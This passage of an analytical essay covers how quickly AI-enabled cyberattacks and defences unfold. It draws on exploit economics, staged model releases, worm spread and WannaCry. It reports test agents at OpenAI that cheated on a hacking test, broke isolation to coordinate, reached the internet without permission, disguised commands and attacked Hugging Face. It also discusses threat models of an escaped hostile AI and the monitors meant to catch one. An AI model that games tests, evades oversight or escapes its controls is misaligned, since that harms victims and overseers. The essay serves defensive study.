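so the more easily the attacker can find replacements, the less it risks by using what it has. With P at 0.9, S at 0.3 and r at 0.8, the threshold falls from 0.44 to about 0.25, while V rises from 0.82 to about 2.36. (V is now the value of having a working flaw together with the ability to replace it.)

An attacker has reason to strike earlier when defenders rediscover its flaws quickly, which weakens it, and also when it can replace flaws quickly, which strengthens it. If hostile AI systems began using zero-days on minor targets, their stockpiles could be expiring or they could have flaws to spare. Defenders would find it hard to tell which from the attacks alone.

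Human developers could rarely replace an exploit in the middle of an attack. Ablon and Bogart calculated that they took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a usable flaw. AI systems may be much faster. The Hacker News reports that Chainguard confirmed more than a dozen flaws in one open-source project during a six-hour run using Mythos, and that most of them would let an attacker run its own code on a machine without logging in. This is one company's account of one project, and confirming a flaw may take less work than building an exploit that works reliably on an unfamiliar network.

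In the hospital example, G is also six hours. If the hospital closed the AI's way in after three hours, a new six-hour search would end three hours after the AI had hoped to finish, unless many copies of the AI could divide the work or it had started searching before it needed to. The flaw would also have to be in software that the hospital runs and the AI could still reach. Hospitals use specialised programs whose code is not public, and the AI might have to steal a copy of one before it could search it thoroughly. If the staff had already disconnected the backup server, a new flaw in that server's software would not help the AI.

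## When a new AI capability reaches attackers before defenders

A flaw that nobody could find in March may be easy to find in April if a much better AI model appears in between. Defenders who get the model first can repair what it finds before anyone attacks. Attackers who get it first can build a stockpile that no defender has the tools to rediscover. If defenders gain access to a capability on day t_D and attackers on day t_A, the defensive lead time is

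L = t_A − t_D

L depends on how the capability spreads. A developer can make L positive by giving selected defenders access to a new model before anyone else has one as capable. If the developer publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, both sides get it on the same day and L is zero. This still favours attackers at first, because they can exploit a flaw as soon as they find it, whereas defenders have to write a patch and get people to install it. L may be negative if the new model is itself the attacker, because it has its abilities while still inside the company training it, when outside defenders may have nothing as good.

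### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a lead over attackers. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

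The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos found was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and it let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw had survived for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

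Within weeks the partners were finding flaws faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also used Mythos to search over 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security researchers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged 1,587 to be real, but only 1,094 to be high or critical.

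By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who are often volunteers, and knew of patches for 75. Only six weeks had passed, and Anthropic expected many more patches. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, partly because people were already sending them poor AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Businesses that used another Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely, Anthropic says, because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

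In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. In October the company replaced membership with three levels of access for vetted security teams. The figures for open-source software show how far repairs had got by then. The May column comes from a copy of Anthropic's dashboard on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list, and the November column from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

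| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, the number without a known patch tripled. Maintainers patched about three flaws a day between the two dates. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more.

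The real backlog of reported flaws is probably smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some will be false alarms, and maintainers will decide that others aren't worth fixing. However, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, and Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 independently checked reports. Even allowing for duplicates, thousands of confirmed flaws had probably not yet been reported to maintainers. A hostile AI that broke into Anthropic or one of these firms could steal a stockpile of zero-days instead of finding its own.

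Outsiders have questioned how serious the flaws are. Writing for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, Garrity (2026) examined the public records about five months after the launch in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had graded, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. He also found that Anthropic's headline total was 421 patches but its detailed list had 202. Somebody had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, which is a small sign that others find the same flaws and that stockpiles lose their value as a result.

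In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust figures they can't check. Anthropic has a reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since they would help attackers. But if Schneier is right about other models, the partners had less of a head start than Anthropic thought, because attackers could already have been using those models.

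### OpenAI's staged release of Astra

OpenAI chose a different arrangement for GPT-6 Astra in September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one test, OpenAI gave it 20 recently disclosed flaws in the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and it also found and used two zero-days. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but make it refuse advanced hacking work. A small group of testers would get the full cyber functions first, followed by vetted defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but the company would not name them.

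An attacker would have had to steal Mythos Preview or get into an approved organisation's account to use it. Astra is available to the public, so the defenders' lead depends on how well its safeguards work. When OpenAI tested tricks meant to get forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards monitor what the model does, so an attacker can't necessarily use the answers to the remaining 8.5 per cent. But an attacker who got past all the safeguards on the day of release would have had Astra's capabilities before most defenders did.

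Approved defenders don't all get the same help either. In August, OpenAI set up two levels of access, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for specialists. It then tested its models on requests such as bypassing a login or combining flaws into a working attack. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of these requests for ordinary users and 2 per cent for Daybreak Blue members, while the specialist model completed 95 per cent. Daybreak Blue members could still use AI to search code and check patches, but they got almost no extra help with exploiting a flaw to prove it was dangerous.

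In November OpenAI gave some Daybreak Red customers a stronger specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) collects press reports that the model found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox and worked through 948 in the core of Linux for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. The reports differ on whether it wrote exploits or patches for the 948, but according to one, the software's owners had patched everything. If so, the share patched was much higher than the 12 per cent in Anthropic's figures, perhaps because OpenAI's model supplied patches along with its bug reports. However, the numbers come from OpenAI, and Firefox and Linux have far more developers than most open-source projects.

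### How long a lead lasts

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that no developer can keep a dangerous capability scarce for long. Each new leading model costs more to train than the last, but the cost of matching a given level of capability falls quickly. A capability that needs a huge data centre today may run on a gaming computer within a couple of years. Restricting it permanently would mean monitoring a growing number of people and machines, and the restrictions would become less effective over time.

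Toner would instead use what she calls an adaptation buffer, the period after people can foresee what attackers will soon do with AI but before the necessary models are widely available. The buffer can start earlier than the defensive lead time because it requires only a clear forecast. A hospital that will never get access to Mythos can still make offline backups when it learns what Mythos can do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly for reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread, since controlling its spread becomes harder as more companies develop advanced AI.

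Forecasting dangerous capabilities sooner or delaying their spread can lengthen a buffer. Project Glasswing and Daybreak are forms of differential access, which gives defenders fuller use of a capability than other people have. Toner supports such delays as long as nobody mistakes them for a permanent solution. She also proposes training the operators of infrastructure, building the best models into widely used defensive software and planning for recovery from major attacks, though she says she isn't a cybersecurity expert.

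In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published an estimate of how much time defenders would get. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models from Chinese companies with earlier closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. AISI put the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

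If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model that matched it would appear between August and November 2026. AISI warns against such projections because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it had ever measured, and open models might take longer to match them. In June, Anthropic forecast that many companies would have comparable models in 6 to 12 months. By 2 November, maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

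The gap could also be smaller than AISI's tests suggest, since AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. Toner worries that a new technique could suddenly make models that everyone already has much better at hacking. Attackers would then not have to wait for a new release.

### What five months buys

Suppose defenders get a new model on day 0 and use it to find and confirm a serious flaw by day 30. The software's developer releases a patch two weeks later, on day 44, which is the average delay that Anthropic reported. A bank installs the patch in 10 days and is safe from day 54. A hospital group that can interrupt its systems only twice a year takes 180 days and is not safe until day 224. Attackers with an equal model need five days to find the flaw and build an exploit. Apart from the two weeks, these figures are invented.

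With a lead of five months, or 150 days, the attackers are ready on day 155. The bank has been safe for 101 days by then, but the hospital group will be exposed for another 69. The result changes with the lead:

| When attackers get an equal model | Bank exposed for | Hospital group exposed for |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days before defenders | 109 days | 279 days |
| The same day | 49 days | 219 days |
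| 5 months after defenders | 0 days | 69 days |
| 7 months after defenders | 0 days | 9 days |

The table assumes attackers have to find the flaw themselves, but a published patch can show them where it is. Suppose a hospital program sets aside room for 64 characters of a patient's name but never checks the name's length. The patch adds a line that rejects longer names. An attacker who compares the old and new versions will notice that line and can guess that a very long name would overwrite something else in memory. That attack still works on every machine that hasn't installed the patch.

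Attackers who work this way can use an older model, because writing an exploit for a known flaw is easier than finding the flaw. If they need a week, they are ready on day 51. The bank is then exposed for 3 days and the hospital group for 173, whether the defenders' lead is five months or seven. Once the patch is out, a longer lead doesn't help the hospital group, which needs to install the patch faster or protect the program in some other way, such as disconnecting it from the internet.

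Software companies already try to limit this danger. People who find a flaw follow a long-standing convention of waiting about 45 days after a patch appears before they publish the details, so that users have time to update. The patch itself is public during that time. Anthropic also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which reveals nothing about the flaw but lets Anthropic prove later what it had found and when.

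Forty-five days would be plenty for the bank but far too few for the hospital group. Slow patching let WannaCry disrupt hospitals across England in 2017, when it spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about two months earlier. The figures from Project Glasswing don't measure whether organisations now install fixes faster, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when maintainers release the fix, even if few people install it.

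Attackers are probably getting faster. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. But OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a newer test. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a joint warning in June from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The agencies think that AI is shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation, and that nobody can now restrict these abilities to responsible users.

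For a first strike, the slowest organisations matter more than the average one. Suppose 4,000 organisations run the flawed program and 90 per cent install the patch in time. That leaves 400 exposed, which is as many as the hostile AI in the story attacks. A good lead for defenders would still stop a plan that needed the bank in particular, but it would do much less against a plan that could use any 400 victims.

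### Who gets the head start

The best argument for restricted access is that a few organisations write the software that everyone else uses. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, which protected every hospital that installed the update. Giving the model to all those hospitals on the same day would have been riskier, because one careless or dishonest user could have passed its findings to an attacker.

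This argument works less well for software that only a few organisations use. A small water company may have control programs that no Glasswing member maintains and settings that only its own staff could check. It may also need a capable model during an attack, when there is no time to wait for approval. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that AI models refused legitimate requests from many defenders. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

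ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* points out that developers have to draw up their lists of approved organisations without knowing who will be attacked next. It argues that most states and companies may have to rely on open-weight models in the near term, as Hugging Face did. Nobody can take an open-weight model away from defenders, but it gives them no lead, because attackers can download it on the same day.

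Defenders who rely on another country's AI models can also lose access if that country's government orders it. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to the two models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it had seen the method reveal only a few minor, already known flaws.

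Anthropic meant Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted government cyber defenders and research partners, according to the Estonian technology site AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Britain's AI minister responded that the cut-off had raised the question of technological sovereignty. Anthropic's other models kept working, and by October it was offering a newer version of Mythos to approved teams. Still, a coalition that relied on one company's model could lose access to it in an evening. If Anthropic understood the government's reason correctly, a hostile AI might be able to cause such a shutdown by publishing a way around the model's safeguards just before it attacked.

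Developers have since widened foreign access in some places. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the European Union's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among its users, and Ukraine uses the company's tools to protect civilian infrastructure. A national agency with its own access can find flaws in locally important software and share the fixes, so a small hospital may benefit without having access itself. But the agency can also lose its access, so it would be sensible to keep an open-weight model ready, even if that model is several months behind.

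### When the new model is the attacker

Toner says her argument is about people misusing AI, and that she is much less hopeful that adaptation will work against AI systems that try to take over. One reason for doubt is that an attacking AI may have a new capability before defenders do. In the July attack on Hugging Face, one of the models OpenAI was testing was more capable than any it had released. Hugging Face had no access to that model, so it could not have prepared by running it on its own systems.

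Keeping a new model secret therefore helps against human attackers but may help a hostile model. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January, investigates its dangers, and gives it to outside defenders on 2 March. If the model escaped at the start, it has the capability 60 days before they do. In the earlier example, the attacker then has an exploit ready 55 days before the defenders start looking, and the bank is exposed for 109 days even though it does everything quickly. Sharing the model earlier with trusted outsiders would shorten that period but give human attackers more chances to steal it.

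If the shared model is hostile, Kokotajlo's worry about asking the attacker to design the defences also applies. The model could report thousands of ordinary flaws while withholding those most useful for an attack, so that its copies outside could exploit them. Checking the same code with a different company's model could reveal some of the withheld flaws, but that model could miss others.

During this period, the developer is the defender in the best position to act. OpenAI lists a model acting on its own as a separate danger from misuse, and recognises that this danger exists during training as well as after release. After the Hugging Face attack, the company paused some of its training for two weeks while it improved how it isolates and monitors its systems. Classifiers also read Astra's reasoning and stop actions that appear unauthorised. These precautions can prevent an escape or catch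 one early, but they do little to protect a hospital once the model is running on somebody else's computers.

Outside defenders may still have an equally good model from another company. For example, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026, and AISI measured an unusually large jump in cyber skill with each. If either had escaped, defenders could have used the other, and the attacker's lead might have lasted only weeks. But a model that escaped from a company six months ahead of its rivals could keep its lead for most of those six months.

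## How fast an attack spreads and how soon it is noticed

An AI with better hacking skills than anyone else still has to get into its victims' networks before they react. It can try to spread faster than people can respond, or it can work quietly to avoid being noticed. Doing both is difficult because the fastest ways to spread an attack also make it easy to see.

### How fast a worm can grow

SQL Slammer was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. On 25 January 2003 it began sending copies of itself to random internet addresses. Any computer that received a copy and ran a vulnerable version of Microsoft's database software became infected and started doing the same.

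Let i be the share of vulnerable computers that the worm has infected. Let K be the number of new victims that each infected computer finds per second at the start, when almost every vulnerable computer is still uninfected. Later, more of the copies reach computers that already have the worm, and only a fraction 1 − i of the hits produce a new infection. The infected share therefore grows at the rate

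di/dt = K × i × (1 − i)

This is the logistic equation. At first the number of infections doubles every (ln 2) ÷ K seconds, and growth slows as uninfected computers run out. A worm that starts with a share i₀ reaches a share i after

t = (1/K) × [ln(i ÷ (1 − i)) − ln(i₀ ÷ (1 − i₀))]

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that Slammer infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, which makes K about 0.082. The same team's longer article, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), counted about 75,000 infected computers. If the worm started from one computer, the formula predicts that it infected half of them in 2 minutes 18 seconds and 90 per cent in 2 minutes 45 seconds.

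The measurements fit the formula fairly well. Slammer's total scanning rate stopped rising after about three minutes, and within ten minutes it had infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable computers. The last stage may have taken longer than the formula predicts because the worm was clogging the networks it used. At the worm's peak, 75,000 infected computers sent 55 million copies a second, or about 730 each, down from an average of 4,000 each in the early phase. Moore and colleagues also could not tell exactly when most of the infections happened, so the worm may have reached 90 per cent well before ten minutes had passed.

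Their other figures are roughly consistent with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so the 75,000 vulnerable computers held about one address in 57,000. A computer sending 4,000 copies a second would find a new victim about every 14 seconds, which gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds. A doubling time of 8.5 seconds would require about 88,000 vulnerable computers, and the team thought the true number was higher than its count.

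Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, even though it was early on a Saturday morning, but almost every vulnerable computer was already infected. In the timing test's terms, G was at most ten minutes and the response took about an hour. The Code Red worm of 2001 was slower, doubling every 37 minutes. By the same formula, it would have needed about 13 hours to go from one computer to 90 per cent of the 359,000 it infected, long enough for people to respond. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could stop a worm as fast as Slammer.

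### Why fast spread is noisy

The Slammer worm found victims by guessing addresses, and for each vulnerable computer it reached, it sent about 57,000 copies to other addresses. Some went to networks with no computers on them, where nobody has a good reason to send anything. The University of Wisconsin recorded all the traffic to one such network. At the worm's peak, a block of 65,000 unused addresses would have received around 840 copies a second on average. The traffic also overloaded ordinary networks, which led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

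Guessing works much less well when few computers are vulnerable. With a tenth as many, each infected computer takes ten times as long to find a new victim. The table applies Slammer's scanning rate to smaller groups of targets, again starting from one infected computer.

| Vulnerable computers | Early doubling time | Time to infect 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 8.5 seconds | under 3 minutes |
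| 20,000 | 32 seconds | 9 minutes |
| 400 | 27 minutes | 5 hours |

A hostile AI that wanted four hundred particular victims would therefore do badly with a worm like Slammer. It could scan every address from a thousand rented servers in about 18 minutes, but the scan would be just as noisy. It would do better to list its targets in advance, as the AI in the story does during its weeks of study. Then it would not have to guess addresses, and the unused networks would record nothing.

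Slammer also kept scanning after it had run out of victims, which made it easy to identify. Moore and colleagues thought that if it had stopped after ten minutes, people would probably have taken hours or days to identify it, and might never have found some of the infected computers. A worm that spreads quickly and then stops scanning could leave an attacker with tens of thousands of machines to use later.

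Infecting many computers isn't a strategic gain in itself. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver warned in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002) that someone who controlled vast numbers of computers could flood networks with traffic and steal or corrupt information. The Slammer worm was programmed only to copy itself, and its victims were whoever happened to run the database software it exploited. Its traffic also cut many infected sites off from the internet, which would have made it hard to steal data from them.

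Slammer could spread so fast partly because it was only 376 bytes long. An AI model of 400 gigabytes would take about nine hours to copy over the 100-megabit connections that servers had at the time. A connection a hundred times faster would cut this to about five minutes, but the receiving computer would also need enough AI chips to run the model. If the AI instead put only small programs on its victims' machines, as Dubber and Lazar suggest, it would have to exchange messages with those programs, and defenders could look for the messages too.

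### A practice attack with no defenders

Once inside a network, an attacker has to find the machines it wants and take control of them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test of this called "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first looking around to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

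Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still getting further as it approached that limit, so AISI expects that more tokens would produce better results.

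The model succeeded in only three of ten attempts, a small sample, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. Against four hundred copies of this network, it might take over as few as 27 or as many as 260. The test also doesn't measure G, because the 20 hours are an estimate for people and AISI plots the model's progress against tokens, not hours.

AISI lists several ways in which the simulation is easier than a real attack. The model was given access to the network, so it didn't have to break in. There were no defenders and few defensive tools, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, so it could keep trying different approaches without hiding its activity. In a hospital with a working security team, any of the 32 steps might have given it away. On AISI's averages, the seven failed attempts got through about 18 steps each,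 and in a real network those steps would also have left evidence for investigators.

AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. The model failed a second simulation involving industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence about whether it could sabotage a power station.

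### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved a real company with people and AI systems watching its network. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools and act without step-by-step instructions. The agents worked in closed environments with some safeguards switched off. The test had 898 tasks, and according to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of them. Many agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat.

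Two staff members of METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to leave one another messages. More than 50 joined in the first few hours, and between 8 and 13 July the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and agents that accepted them often passed parts to others. They agreed on signals for claiming a job or telling others to stop. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

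Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company as saying it believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were cheating, but think they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, and less to steal answers.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. On 26 May one of its teams saw an agent using the message system and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the test itself, but the people on call advised that it could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal software store, OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. The company took the store offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again by another route.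 OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for security incidents had not understood the significance of the messages between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats this as a failure both to see warnings and to act on them. In the timing test, the delay on 27 June belongs to D, because someone had noticed the activity and decided that it wasn't serious.

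The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours they had administrator-level control in several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 servers in one important part of the company's systems and downloaded four private collections of code. The Slammer worm infected almost two thousand times as many machines but took nothing from them.

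Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says only that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday at the earliest, the agents had high-level access for most of a day before anyone noticed. An AI system that sorts security warnings raised the alarm, and the company then used AI to analyse the attack in hours rather than the usual days. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have delayed its response.

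The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that security researchers found the attack conspicuous and its techniques old. Hugging Face may also have been lucky that many of the agents stopped early on 12 July when their test runs finished, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Activity on the message system fell sharply by the end of 13 July. The attack's length is therefore a poor guide to how long Hugging Face would have needed to drive out an attacker that kept going.

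### Four different delays

"Detection" can mean noticing that something is wrong, working out who is responsible, telling the people affected, or stopping the attacker. At Hugging Face and OpenAI, these happened on different days.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Between about 13 and 16 July | 19 July, through a separate attack on its own systems |
| Attribute | 20 July, after OpenAI made contact | 20 July |
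| Notify | Told the public on 16 July | Told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |
| Contain | Had removed the intruder and rebuilt affected servers by 16 July | Began stopping the test on 19 July; shut down the last related model on 29 July |

Hugging Face repaired its systems without knowing who had attacked it, and its disclosure said it could not tell which AI model was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a worried customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had saved, and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two in response to the attack. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

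A victim that contains an attack without identifying the attacker protects itself, but the attacker may be free to try someone else. From 13 to 19 July, the agents' models were still running at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents in the same test attacked OpenAI's own systems. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 entries from a company store of passwords and keys. A hospital group would probably take longer to respond, because OpenAI owned the machines, employed security specialists and needed nobody else's permission.

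OpenAI has since set itself much shorter time limits. An AI system that reads the models' reasoning should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company made this judgement after it knew what to look for, and an alert alone did not stop the test on 27 June. The outside investigators did not examine OpenAI's response, so most of the information about these delays comes from the two companies involved.

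Notification took far longer in another case involving OpenAI. Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government heard on 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after OpenAI knew. An organisation that hears this late can't warn others or change its passwords in time to affect an attack that lasts hours.

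The company that supplies an AI model sometimes notices an attack before the victims do. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its model Claude, which led it to a Chinese operation it named GTG-1002. It then spent about ten days working out the operation's full extent. An escaped AI running on hacked servers would have no supplier watching it, so its victims would have to notice the attack themselves.

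### Attacks that nobody has found

These delays are a biased sample because they come only from attacks that somebody eventually noticed. Suppose 60 of 100 intrusions are noisy and 40 are quiet. If defenders find 90 per cent of the noisy ones and 10 per cent of the quiet ones, the public record will contain 54 noisy intrusions and 4 quiet ones. Noisy intrusions would then make up 93 per cent of the record, though they are only 60 per cent of all intrusions.

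Records of recent intrusions are also biased towards short delays before detection, because an intrusion that began in June 2026 and takes a year to discover isn't in them yet. Some bias runs the other way, because companies have little reason to publicise an attack that they stopped in its first minutes, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

None of the AI systems in these cases has been shown to want lasting power. The agents at Hugging Face wanted to pass a test and had little reason to hide from the company's security staff, though they did try to hide from the program they thought would mark their work. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 per cent of the records they checked, agents had disguised some of their commands as different ones, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the records its monitoring systems read, and that there was little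 sign of agents trying to deceive human reviewers.

The agents' main target was also a single company, and most of them stopped when their test ended. Their success over a weekend is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could manage four hundred organisations at once.

Tests could provide some of the missing evidence. AISI plans simulations with active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack. If AISI also rewarded the model for staying hidden, it could measure N for quiet attacks as well as noisy ones.

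## How quickly many separate defenders can act together

In the story of the four hundred victims, each organisation at first knows only about its own problems. Before the coalition can respond together, someone has to establish that the incidents are part of one attack and share evidence other defenders can use. The members then have to agree on what to protect first, work out who has the legal right to act, and often change systems that belong to someone else.

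Where victims report matters a great deal. Suppose each of the four hundred victims independently has a 5 per cent chance of noticing and reporting the attack in the first hour, so about 20 reports arrive. Suppose an analyst needs ten similar reports to suspect a single attack. If all the reports go to one office, the chance that it receives at least ten is above 99 per cent. If each victim picks one of five offices at random and the offices don't share reports, the chance that any office receives at least ten is about 4 per cent.

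### WannaCry in English hospitals

On Friday 12 May 2017, the WannaCry worm began locking computers and demanding payment. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes how the National Health Service (NHS) in England responded.

NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking hospitals to install Microsoft's patch, but nobody checked whether they did. It had also inspected the security of 88 of the 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. None had passed, but NHS Digital had no power to make a trust fix anything.

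The first trusts reported problems late that morning. NHS England's emergency team heard about them at 1:06 pm and declared a major incident at 4 pm. The national bodies did not agree until 6:45 pm that NHS England would lead the response. By then, 5 hours 39 minutes had passed since its team first heard, almost as long as the AI in the hospital example needs for its whole attack. The Department of Health had a plan that set out everyone's role but had never tested it locally, and the NHS had never rehearsed for a national cyberattack. Some hospitals called NHS England, while others called NHS Digital or the police. Many had no working email, so staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones.

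WannaCry disrupted at least 80 NHS trusts but locked computers at only 34 of them. Some of the other 46 shut down their own email and other systems because no advice had reached them in time. Others relied on data from an infected trust. According to the National Audit Office, changing their internet-facing firewalls would have protected trusts even without the patch. An early message recommending this might have spared some trusts the shutdown.

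A security researcher slowed the WannaCry worm by accident. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, the researcher, MalwareTech (2017), recalls checking a British platform for sharing information about threats at around 10 am. When he came home from lunch at about 2:30, the platform was full of reports from the NHS, according to his account quoted in Pixel Envy's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Ransomware Attack*. He got a copy of the worm, saw that it tried to contact an unregistered web address, and registered the address. Healthcare Innovation's *How One Cybersecurity Expert Worked Out a “Kill Switch”* explains that he had done the same with several thousand other addresses and did not yet know what this one would do. WannaCry was written to shut down if the address replied, so it stopped locking computers that evening.

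The sharing platform worked well, because it let someone with no official role see the pattern within hours. The rest was luck, and a careful attacker would leave out such a switch. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that three days later the security company found a new version with a different address and registered that address too.

Installing the patch took longer than stopping the worm. By Sunday evening, more than two days into a national emergency, 44 per cent of family doctors' practices in England had the necessary patches. Most practices close at weekends, which limited the harm but probably also slowed the patching. Although the patch was free and had been available for two months, R was still measured in days for many organisations.

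### How fast and how widely to quarantine

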